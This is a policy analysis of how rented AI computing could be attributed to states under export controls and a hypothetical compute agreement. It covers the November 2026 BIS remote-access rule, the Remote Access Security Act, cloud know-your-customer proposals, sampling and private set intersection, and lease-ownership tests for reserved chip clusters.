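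Until November 2026, US export controls mostly did not regulate who used a chip remotely. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", meaning goods, software and technology, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In January 2009 BIS, the agency that runs the controls, issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud falls outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014.

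An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains how BIS has interpreted the word "export". Shipping hardware abroad is an export, and so is making software available for download there. Letting a foreign customer run software on an American server is not an export if the customer can't download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. Renting out a chip fits the last case well, because the hardware stays in the data centre and the customer receives only the results of its own calculations.

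The law therefore applied to the item and its destination, so Chinese firms could rent offshore the chips they could not buy. According to Freshfields, this gap led to the growth of companies in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that rent chips to customers in restricted countries.

### The Commerce rule of November 2026

BIS has now narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule may still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment.

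Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to certain users. These users are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. The licence covers the shipment of the chips, and the rule still doesn't treat rental as an export. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it can apply even when the user rents through a reseller. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

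In the example, the Singapore subsidiary would count as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The size threshold for the rental is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. The subsidiary's 2,000 chips total 31.6 million, so the American cloud would need a licence to ship chips to Japan for this customer.

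The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If a data centre starts providing significant computing to such companies after the original export, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

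BIS also uses the parent test to exempt companies from a licence requirement. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as certain reports are filed. An American company's subsidiary in Singapore can therefore receive chips without the licence that a locally owned company would need.

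Headquarters and ownership can still point to different states. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, but the licence requirement depends on headquarters. A company in Singapore owned personally by three Chinese citizens has no Chinese parent company, so it might not need a licence even though the investigation would reveal its owners.

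This is the closest existing rule to a use rule, but it controls access and does not record how much each state uses. The threshold is a speed, so the length of the rental makes no difference. A Chinese firm that rents 700 H100s in one data centre for a year stays below it while using 6.1 million chip-hours. A firm that rents 1,000 H100s is above it, even if it keeps them for only a week and uses 168,000 chip-hours. BIS also applies the threshold separately to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" data centres that work as a unified whole. A firm with 700 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centres could apparently stay below it, whereas an account of use would include all 7,000.

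### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate has a companion bill, S. 3519. The two bills differ considerably in the users and services they cover, as described in the Freshfields article and in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

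| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea; entities located or headquartered there; persons under their jurisdiction |
| Services | Access through any network connection, apparently including finished software (SaaS) | Raw machines only (IaaS) |
| Items | Anything subject to US export regulations | Items on the Commerce Control List, which sets technical specifications for controlled products |

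The House text does not need a nationality test, because the Singapore subsidiary is a foreign person whoever owns it, and so is a Japanese carmaker. The bill would leave BIS to decide in later regulations which countries, chips and uses to restrict. Under the bill's knowledge standard, remote access counts only if there was at least negligence about whether it was taking place.

The Senate text does need such a test. In the example, the subsidiary is in Singapore, and IAPS's summary of the definition doesn't mention a parent's headquarters. The engineers in Shanghai are clearly under Chinese jurisdiction, so the bill would probably cover their access. If they moved to Singapore, coverage could depend on whether "headquartered" refers to the subsidiary or to the whole group. BIS's November rule avoids this problem by naming the ultimate parent.

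The choice of services creates another gap. IAPS points out that the Senate text would cover a firm that rents bare machines to train a model, but not the same firm training on a platform the provider manages (PaaS). IAPS recommends adding PaaS, including managed services for training or running AI models. This makes sense for a use rule too, since the chips do the same work and the customer gets the same model in both cases. Including software as a service (SaaS) could extend BIS's authority to AI models that people use online, a much wider power than control over rented chips.

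On 30 July 2026, the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate. The November rule achieves part of the bill's purpose under existing law, but only by attaching conditions to chips, whereas the bill would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself.

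### Nvidia's 51 per cent condition

Shortly before the Commerce rule, Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter described the condition, which applies only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams gave the instruction verbally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

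Press accounts disagree on what the 51% measures. Stan's article describes a share of services. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* refers to a share of overall business, which operators would now have to track. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls it a revenue threshold. A later article, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), describes a refusal to sell to customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Because there is no written instruction, there is also no public definition of a Chinese company, so it is unclear whether the Singapore subsidiary would count as one.

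A customer group's share of revenue can differ a lot from its share of chip-hours. Suppose a cloud provider sells 100 million chip-hours in a year. Chinese customers buy 60 million at a discounted $2 each, and other customers buy 40 million at $3.25. The provider earns $120 million from Chinese customers and $130 million from the others. Its non-Chinese share is 52% by revenue, which meets the condition, but only 40% by chip-hours. Selling more storage or technical support to non-Chinese customers would raise their revenue share further without changing who used the chips.

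Counting chips without adjusting for their speed is not much better. A cloud could rent 4,900 new GB200 chips to Chinese firms and 5,100 V100s from 2017 to everyone else. Non-Chinese customers would have 51% of the chips but only about 5% of the computing, measured in H100-equivalents.

Even an accurate share would not limit the amount of computing that Chinese firms use. A cloud with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese firms, while one with 1,000 could rent them only 490. Each new non-Chinese customer also makes room for more Chinese use. A share may be good enough for a chip supplier that wants to avoid clouds that mainly serve China. But a state's allowance would have to be set in chip-hours, added up across all providers.

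### Objections to looking behind the renter

One objection is that a state extends its law into other countries when it looks at who is behind a foreign company. In the example, an American rule would govern a Singapore-registered company's contract for machines in Japan. The November rule applies even to foreign-made equipment that contains the controlled chips, however small their share of the product. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face measures such as import restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

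An agreement would avoid much of this problem, because its members would have accepted the test in advance. Entering chip-hours in China's account also doesn't give anyone authority over the Chinese firm. But states outside the agreement wouldn't have accepted the test. If Singapore hadn't joined, it might reasonably refuse to disclose who owns its companies, and the hours would then stay in the wrong account or in none.

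A more practical concern is that a cloud company may have thousands of customers, and tracing the owners of each could take a lot of work, especially for small providers. Checking only customers above a threshold would reduce this work. At BIS's level of about 758 H100s, most customers would need no investigation, and a provider can afford to check a customer that spends millions of dollars a year. Smaller customers could count toward the state of their billing address. This would assign some hours to the wrong state, but probably not many, as long as the provider adds together accounts that belong to the same group.

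The cost also includes business that providers turn away. Stan reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that after the Commerce rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told some cloud companies they would supply none if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. This is far stricter than either the rule or Nvidia's own reported limit. Thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's newer chips, have since gone up for sale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. A seller that fears penalties has good reason to refuse every doubtful customer. An accounting rule might have a milder effect, since a wrong entry could be corrected later, but a state close to its limit would still press its firms to cut back.

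Multinational firms are the hardest case for the parent test. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Sweden, but its majority owner is Geely, a Chinese company. Under the parent test, Volvo's rented computing would count toward China even if Swedish engineers used all of it to design cars in Gothenburg. Sweden might be glad to keep its allowance, but China could fairly object to using up its own on work that it gets little from. Defenders of the test can reply that Geely could redirect the computing, and that letting firms divide their use between states would encourage them to assign it to whichever states had allowance left.

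That reply is stronger for a subsidiary that a parent set up to rent chips than for an established company with its own management and shareholders. An agreement could make an exception for the established company, reassigning its hours only if both states concerned approved. It could also divide a joint venture's chip-hours by ownership share. If the Shanghai firm sold 51% of its subsidiary to the Emirati fund, 49% of the 17.5 million chip-hours, or about 8.6 million, would still count as China's.

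## The customer records that attribution needs

To attribute a chip-hour to a state, a provider needs its billing records, which show which chips each customer rented, where and for how long. It also needs to know who the customer is, which company controls it and whether it sublets the chips. Providers know much less about this, and what they do know often comes from the customer. Know-your-customer (KYC) schemes, modelled on the checks that banks make, could supply some of the missing information. But most KYC proposals for computing are designed to find a few dangerous customers, whereas a national total has to cover nearly all customers or include a good estimate of the rest.

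### The smallest usable record

No law or agreement prescribes a record for assigning computing to states. The table shows a minimal hypothetical record. The customer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company, and it rents 2,000 H100s in Japan from an American cloud provider.

| Field | Entry | Who holds it now | How to verify it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company name and Singapore registration number | Provider | Company register | The company is a shell, or one firm has several accounts |
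| Owners | Shanghai firm, 100% | Customer, perhaps its bank | Registers, filings, commercial databases | Someone holds shares on another's behalf |
| Controlling parent | Shanghai firm, headquarters in China | Customer; the provider in some cases | Trace the owners up to the top company | The trail ends in a country with secret registers |
| Reseller status | Not a reseller | Customer | Signed declaration, public advertisements | The customer sublets without saying so |
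| Site | Data centre in Japan | Provider | Inspection, signal timing | Staged inspection |
| Chip type | H100 | Provider | Serial numbers, purchase records | Swapped labels |
| Contract period | 1 January to 31 December | Provider and customer | Compare both copies with the invoices | Unrecorded extension |
| Chip-hours | 17.5 million | Provider | Allocation logs, total hours of installed chips | Hours booked to the wrong customer |

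The provider needs the last four fields to run its data centre and bill the customer, and an inspector can compare some of them with the actual machines. But inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines actually run. Another way to verify the site is to time how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. The firmware for this would cost under $1 million to develop, and the network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

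The parent test assigns a customer's computing to the state of its controlling parent, and the list of owners is mainly evidence of who that parent is. The November 2026 Commerce rule gives data centres a reason to find out whether a large customer's parent is in a restricted country. Once a provider has ruled that out, this part of the rule gives it no reason to record whether the parent is French or Japanese.

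The parent company can also change during a contract. If the Shanghai firm sold its subsidiary to a Japanese company on 1 July, about 8.7 million chip-hours would count toward China's total and 8.8 million toward Japan's. The provider would need the date of the sale, which it would miss if it checked ownership only when the customer opened its account.

The record leaves out what the customer computed, because that does not affect a state's total. It also leaves out the home addresses and passport numbers that banks collect. A provider might need some of these details to confirm who controls a small private company, but it would not have to pass them on.

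### Checks on the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require identity checks on customers who use more than a set amount of computing. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the number of operations used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. This should rarely happen, because a firm that wants thousands of connected chips normally has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff first.

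For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number or similar identifier, and the names of directors and board members. It would also collect the names, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of the beneficial owners. It would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and where relevant investigate any firms that the customer sublet chips to. It would report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile, for example because the source of its money was unclear.

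The authors wanted a high threshold because they were concerned with the most capable models. They expected most customers to fall far below or well above it, leaving few borderline cases. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS that December, Heim and Egan (2023) supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Executive Order 14110. They calculated that reaching it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s at 40% utilization and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Fewer than a dozen developers trained models at that scale, so the checks would cost the industry as a whole little.

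### Checks on every foreign customer

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), proposed in January 2024, took nearly the opposite approach. It would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service to have a written "customer identification program" for all their foreign customers, with no minimum size. The requirement would have covered free trials and customers that never used an AI chip, although a provider could have applied for an exemption if it had a good system for deterring abuse.

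Before opening an account, the provider would have had to obtain the customer's name, principal place of business, country of incorporation, payment details and beneficial owners, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It would have kept these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners, and the provider to recheck its information periodically.

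The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The percentage test is weak by itself because five founders with 20% each would all fall below it, although the control test might still catch one of them. The definition also covers only people, not companies, which makes attribution harder. Suppose the Shanghai parent is listed on a stock exchange, has no large shareholder and is run by a Canadian citizen. The provider could correctly record the Canadian as the beneficial owner without ever recording the Shanghai company's name. Egan and Heim's list has no separate entry for parent companies either. A provider would often come across the parent while looking for the owners, but a use account should explicitly require the parent's name and headquarters.

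The proposal would also have required an American provider to ensure that each foreign reseller ran the same kind of identification programme. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The Indonesian reseller in the example would therefore have had to identify the subsidiary and the French firm behind it. But that information could have stayed in Indonesia, because the American provider would have had to hand over the reseller's written procedures on request, but not its customer list.

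Providers would also have had 15 days to report a transaction after learning that it could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and given the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of chip. No other part of the proposal linked a customer's identity to an amount of computing. The annual filings would have listed the number of customers, the foreign resellers and the number of unverified foreign accounts, but not chip-hours. Commerce could not have calculated any country's use from these filings, even though providers would have held most of the necessary data.

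The proposal seems never to have become law, though Commerce does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules before the end of 2024. A copy collected in March 2025 still listed the proposal as not enacted. By then Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports and the reseller duties, was no longer in force. The identification programme also rested on an earlier order, from January 2021. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group, was still calling for KYC requirements on cloud providers in June 2026, which suggests that no general requirement existed. The November 2026 rule does not create one either.

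### Auditing the checks

Someone also has to make sure that providers carry out their checks. In banking, according to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers.

Avellar and Grunewald propose checks and audits for companies that export AI chips. In high-risk cases, the exporter would collect the buyer's full ownership structure, including parent companies and each shareholder's percentage stake. It would screen the names against US government lists of restricted parties, probably with commercial software, and file a form confirming the result. Auditors accredited by BIS would then check whether the exporter had done this properly. They would file their reports in a standard machine-readable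 format, so that BIS could automatically compare them with export licences and shipping records to find customers without a report.

The authors rate both methods as moderately effective and not invasive. The software's accuracy depends on its ownership data, which may omit a well-hidden owner. The audits rely on exporters to report the customers that exceed the size threshold. A dishonest exporter could leave them out, although the comparison with shipping records should catch some of these cases.

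The proposal covers chip sales and would need some changes to cover cloud rental. Avellar and Grunewald say their enhanced checks work before a sale but not as continuous monitoring. Because a cloud customer may stay for years, the provider would have to repeat the checks, perhaps at each renewal and whenever the customer reported a new owner. The automatic comparison would use billing records instead of shipping records. Every billed chip-hour would have to belong either to a customer with a recorded parent or to a separate total for unidentified customers. BIS already requires similar regular reports from some chip factories, which must file quarterly KYC information about certain companies whose chips they make.

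### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold that works well for safety can make a national total nearly useless. Suppose firms with French parent companies rent 400 million chip-hours in a year. One AI developer uses 100 million, 20 large companies use 8 million each, 2,000 smaller firms use 60,000 each, and 20,000 very small customers use 1,000 each. These figures are invented, but the thresholds in the second and third rows of the table come from real rules. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. The size limit in the November 2026 rule is about 758 H100s, or 6.6 million chip-hours over a full year.

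| Threshold per customer | Customers identified | Chip-hours counted | Share of France's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,021 | 400 million | 100% |
| 70 million chip-hours (10²⁶ operations) | 1 | 100 million | 25% |
| 6.6 million chip-hours (758 H100s for a year) | 21 | 260 million | 65% |
| 50,000 chip-hours | 2,021 | 380 million | 95% |

The 10²⁶ threshold finds the one customer that could have trained a very large model, as Egan and Heim intended, but it misses three quarters of France's use. Multiplying every country's count by four would not fix this, because countries differ in how concentrated their use is. If a single Japanese firm used 400 million chip-hours, the same amount as all of France, and no other Japanese firm rented any, the threshold would count all of Japan's use. Japan's official total would then be four times France's.

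A state with a limit on its computing use would also have a reason to keep its customers small. For example, it could fund twenty medium-sized AI companies instead of one large one. This might not reduce safety if none of them could train a dangerous model, but the state would use far more computing than its account showed.

How much use a threshold misses depends on how use is distributed among customers, and nobody has published that distribution for rented AI chips by country. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far from the threshold, but this concerns the number of customers, not their share of the hours. Epoch AI estimates that five American developers probably use under half of the world's AI computing, which suggests that a count limited to the leading developers would leave out a great deal. But the remaining users include some very large companies, so a somewhat lower threshold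 could include much of what was missed.

### Estimating the rest

Heim and Egan's comment to BIS contains the closest precursor to national use accounts. Besides checks on the largest customers, they recommended that Commerce collect figures from American cloud companies every six months on the computing contracted to each region, to show in one place how much American cloud computing each country was using. A sharp rise in small rentals from China, for instance, could mean that a developer was splitting up its work to stay below the threshold, or that Chinese firms were moving small jobs to American clouds to free their own chips for training. They thought the reports would add little work, since companies probably track these figures for their own business.

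Such totals would include small customers without anyone having to investigate each one. To serve as a national account, though, they would have to be broken down by state rather than region, and measure chip-hours provisioned rather than the amount contracted. Large customers would also have to be checked for a parent company, so that only small ones are counted by address.

A provider could improve on addresses by checking a sample. Suppose that its small customers with Singapore addresses use 140 million chip-hours in a year. An auditor picks 400 of those chip-hours at random and identifies the parent company of the customer that used each one. Customers that use more chip-hours are more likely to be picked, which is appropriate for estimating hours. The auditor has to investigate at most 400 customers. If 60 of the 400 chip-hours belong to firms with Chinese parents, the estimated share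 is 15%, or 21 million chip-hours. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 16 million and 26 million.

That margin covers only random sampling error. If a third of the Chinese-owned firms hid their parent companies well enough to fool the auditor, the estimate would be a third too low however many chip-hours the auditor picked. Sampling is therefore better suited to ordinary small businesses, which have little reason to hide their ownership, than to large customers whose state is near its limit.

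Egan and Heim suggested, for a different purpose, combining their scheme with the identity rules that Commerce was then preparing, so that all customers would get a light check and the largest would get a thorough one. A national count could use a similar split, with full checks on large customers and cheaper methods for the rest, but the threshold for a thorough check should probably be much lower than 10²⁶ operations. In the French example, a threshold of 50,000 chip-hours would leave 5% of the total to estimate, and even a 20% error in that part would change the total by only 1%.

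### Customers with several providers

Criminals who wanted to avoid bank reports on transactions above $10,000 learned to split their money into smaller amounts. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to do the same with computing, by dividing their work into projects below the threshold or renting from several providers. Each provider should be able to spot a customer who uses several of its accounts, but not what that customer rents from other providers.

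Splitting rentals among providers affects a national total less than it affects a safety threshold. Suppose the Shanghai firm rents 500 H100s from each of four providers for a year. If each provider knows the parent company, each reports 4.4 million chip-hours for China, and the sum is the correct 17.5 million without the providers comparing customers. But if providers identify only customers renting more than, say, 758 H100s, all four rentals are too small to check. A lower threshold makes identification harder to avoid, because the firm would have to spread its work over many more providers, and a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips.

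Where a threshold remains, providers could compare their customers without showing each other their full lists. Heim and Egan recommend a technique called private set intersection for customers that are close to the threshold. One common version works as follows:

1. Each provider turns a customer's registration number *x* into another number, *h*(*x*), with a public formula. The first provider raises it to a secret power *a* and the second to a secret power *b*. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number.
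2. The providers exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
3. A customer on both lists now appears as *h*(*x*)^(*ab*) on both, because the order of the powers makes no difference. The providers can see that these entries match, while the others look like random numbers.

This works only if both providers use the same identifier for a customer. If the Shanghai firm rents through a different subsidiary at each provider, the subsidiaries' registration numbers will not match, so the providers would have to identify the parent and compare its number instead. The basic method shows only that a customer is on both lists, not how much computing it uses, although extended versions can add up the hours. A provider could also list a company just to learn whether a rival serves it, so an auditor would need to check that the lists contain only real customers.

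Matching could also help a national account identify subsidiaries that two providers assign to different states because only one of them found the parent. The providers could compare records first by the subsidiary's registration number, then by that number plus the parent's state. A customer that matched only in the first comparison would need another look.

US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. Egan and Heim recommend specific guidance or a new law for computing, though they point out that American authorities have said well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have encouraged providers to join a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing by counting membership in their favour if they applied for an exemption from the identity checks. The sharing might have helped to catch hackers, but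 exempt providers could have ended up with no record of who owned their customers.

Matching doesn't help if no provider knows the real owner. Egan and Heim list some warning signs, such as unclear funding, internet connections from another country and large data transfers to or from it. They also suggest that government investigators make spot checks, which is realistic for very large customers while there are few of them. Some smaller customers' owners will stay hidden. A provider should report those customers' hours as unidentified rather than guess, even if the agreement then assigns the hours provisionally to a state. The unidentified total would also indicate how reliable the rest of the count is.

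### Privacy, cost and outside providers

KYC for cloud customers has met resistance abroad. Allison and Triolo report that in 2024 a group of French AI experts warned President Macron about the American plans. The experts worried about privacy and trade secrets and thought the plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development in other countries. Allison and Triolo also compare the plans with the US Cloud Act, which caused a backlash in France. A foreign AI company might reasonably dislike having to tell the US government when it will train its next model.

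A use account needs much less than this. The provider could keep the customer files and send only a total for each state, and an auditor could check the files. But a total can reveal a company's business. If only one Estonian firm rents advanced chips, then Estonia's total is that firm's total, and competitors would infer from a sudden rise that the firm was probably training a new model. An agreement could keep such figures confidential among its members or publish them after a delay. The totals also show how much the provider sells in each country, which it would want to keep secret. Heim and Egan suggest that information flow only from companies to the government, which would at least keep it from competitors.

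Allison and Triolo describe a system that might be more acceptable to other countries. Under it, AI developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other, and American cloud companies would only confirm that the reports had been made. A French firm could then give the ownership details that attribution needs to the French government instead of the American one. But France would have an interest in accepting a low figure for the firm's computing use, so the provider's own count of chip-hours would still be necessary.

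The cost depends mainly on how many customers need a thorough check. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They argue that compliance would cost far less in computing, because banks must check every customer while cloud companies would check only a handful. This argument is weaker for a national total, which requires checks on more than a handful of customers, though not on all of them. If a thorough check cost $1,000, checking the 2,021 largest customers in the French example would cost about $2 million and cover 95% of the chip-hours. Checking the remaining 20,000 would cost another $20 million and cover the last 5%. These smaller customers each spend about $5,000 a year at $5 per chip-hour, so a check would cost a fifth of their annual spending.

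Compliance is harder for small providers because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of staff and software. Most members of i2Coalition, a trade group that responded to the Commerce proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized businesses. An agreement could let small providers use an accredited checking service or rely on a larger provider's programme. The proposal would have allowed the second option for companies that only resold another provider's services.

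The most serious gap is likely to be providers that don't take part. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. That figure covers all cloud infrastructure, not just AI chips, but it suggests a purely American scheme would miss a large share of customers. Heim and Egan warn that strict American rules could also drive customers to less regulated countries, or lead American companies to transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. They recommend starting with countries that have many data centres, such as Japan, Singapore and the EU members. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips from countries that refuse, but Heim and Egan expect a scheme based on goodwill to work better.

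A register of installed chips would show how much computing was missing from providers' reports. If a provider with 50,000 H100e filed no reports, up to 438 million chip-hours a year would have no known user, more than France's total use in the example. The agreement could count those hours against the host state until the provider identified its customers. This would give the host a strong reason to demand the records, but only if it had joined the agreement and had its own limit.

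## Long reservations of whole clusters

Even when a provider knows who its customer is, it may be unclear how much computing to count toward the customer's state. A customer that rents by the hour gives the chips back when it no longer needs them. With a dedicated reservation, the provider sets aside chips for one customer, often for years, and the customer normally pays whether it uses them or not. A firm that reserves a whole cluster for most of the chips' useful life is in nearly the same position as a firm that bought one. An agreement could count the hours the firm used, all the hours it reserved, or the chips themselves toward the firm's state.

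### What idle chips cost the renter

Suppose an American cloud company rents out H100s for $3 per chip-hour on demand, or $2 with a one-year reservation. A Chinese firm wants 15,000 of them in Malaysia and expects to run jobs on them 60% of the time, or 78.8 million chip-hours a year. Renting those hours on demand would cost $237 million, and the provider would bear the cost of any hours it couldn't rent to someone else. A reservation would cover all 131.4 million chip-hours in the year and cost $263 million, of which $105 million would pay for idle chips.

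At these prices, the reservation is cheaper only if the firm uses the chips more than two thirds of the time. The firm may still want the reservation, since it can't count on finding 15,000 connected chips free whenever it needs them. But it has taken over a risk from the provider, which gets its $263 million even if the firm's project is cancelled in March. Statisticians and accountants both have tests for whether a renter has taken on enough of an owner's position to be treated as an owner.

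### Economic ownership in national statistics

The 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for measuring economies, and the seventh edition of the IMF's balance of payments manual (BPM7) is the standard for transactions between countries. Both distinguish an asset's legal owner from its economic owner. The United Nations, in a draft chapter on leases, defines the economic owner as the party that can claim the benefits of using the asset because it accepts the risks. Under an operating lease, the legal owner keeps the risks and provides the asset as a service. Under a financial lease, the renter takes on the risks, and statisticians treat the renter as if it had bought the asset with a loan from the legal owner.

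The manuals apply this distinction to cloud servers. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft written for both manuals, treats a customer with a long-term contract for dedicated access to a server as its economic owner "if the operating risk is borne by the user". The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing* confirms that the released versions kept this rule. The draft also assigns investment in computing equipment to the owner's economy, even when the equipment is in a foreign data centre. If the Chinese firm bore the operating risk, statisticians would therefore count the 15,000 chips in Malaysia as Chinese investment. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the new SNA in March 2025, and the IMF encourages countries to implement both manuals in 2029–2030.

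The meaning of operating risk is less clear. The Chinese firm pays for idle time, but the provider repairs the machines and at the end of the year gets back chips that may have lost much of their value. The server rule has no minimum term and no method for weighing these risks. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts adds that renting out computers without an operator is typically an operating lease. Its earlier note, *Measurement of Cloud Computing in National Accounts* (2023), says that a company supplying dedicated servers may keep the risks and so remain the servers' economic owner. Under a one-year reservation, the provider probably remains the owner. If the chips are useful for six years and the firm reserves them for all six at a fixed price, the provider has little value left to lose, and the case for treating the firm as the owner is much stronger.

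Statisticians have more detailed guidance for ships and aircraft. The IMF's *Statistical Impact of the Change in Treatment of Operating Leases* reproduces nine indicators from a European guide. A renter looks like the economic owner of an aircraft if it takes most of the profits and losses from operating the aircraft, pays for repairs, has to replace the aircraft after a serious breakdown, or leases it for most of its economic life. Other signs include an option to buy the aircraft cheaply at the end of the lease, and payments that are worth as much as the aircraft.

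All but two of these indicators would also work for a cluster. The first exception is that the renter uses the asset in its main activity, which is true of any AI firm that rents a chip for an hour. The second is that the renter can end the contract at any time. For a cluster, this indicates the opposite, because a firm that can hand back idle chips doesn't bear the risk of paying for them.

### Control under company accounting

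IFRS 16, an international accounting standard for companies, took effect in January 2019 and uses a different test. A contract is a lease if the customer has the right to control the use of an identified asset, which means the customer gets the economic benefits of using the asset and decides how and for what purpose to use it. If the lease lasts more than 12 months, the customer must show it on its balance sheet, unless the asset has a low value. It makes no difference who pays for repairs or who bears the loss in the asset's value as it ages.

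Under IFRS 16, the Chinese firm's contract is a lease, because the firm has a whole cluster to itself and decides what to train on it and when. A normal cloud customer does not have an identified asset, because its jobs run on whichever servers are free. A supplier that can swap the machines throughout the contract, and would gain from doing so, has not leased out any particular ones. Replacing broken machines does not count as swapping. The Chinese firm's contract lasts exactly 12 months, the longest term for which the firm may leave a lease off its balance sheet.

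Statisticians considered following IFRS 16 and decided against it. The standard changed how renters account for leases, but owners still classify them by who holds the risks and rewards of ownership. A provider can therefore list a cluster among its assets while its customer lists the right to use the same cluster. The IMF's *Financial and Operating Leases* objects to this because each asset in the national accounts must appear on only one balance sheet. A treaty that counts chips must likewise assign each cluster to only one state, or the same cluster could be counted twice.

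They also rejected a proposal from the Russian member of the drafting team to treat every lease of a year or more as a financial lease. Aircraft leases show why length is a poor test by itself. The IMF says operating leases for aircraft usually last around 10 years and financial leases around 12, so a one-year rule would have reclassified almost all the operating leases as financial. According to the Comtrade Wiki, a guide to UN trade data, trade statisticians may still fall back on the one-year rule when the two types are hard to tell apart.

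Control is probably the better starting point for a limit on AI computing, because the states that agree to the limit want to know who decides what the chips run. That has little to do with who loses money when the chips become obsolete. But who risks paying for idle time also matters, because a customer that pays for idle chips can normally start using them at any moment.

### A checklist for clusters

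No agreement on AI computing includes a test for long reservations. The hypothetical checklist below combines the accounting criteria with the question of who can switch the cluster off.

| Question | Closer to renting | Closer to owning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hardware identified? | Jobs run on any free machine | The provider commits particular machines and replaces them only for repair | Contract, serial numbers, allocation logs |
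| What share of the chips' useful life does the contract cover? | Hours to months | Most of it | Contract dates, renewals |
| Who pays for idle time? | Provider | Customer | Invoices |
| Can the customer sublet? | No | Yes, and it keeps the income | Contract, resale records |
| Who directs the use? | The provider schedules or restricts jobs | The customer decides what runs and when | Contract, system permissions |
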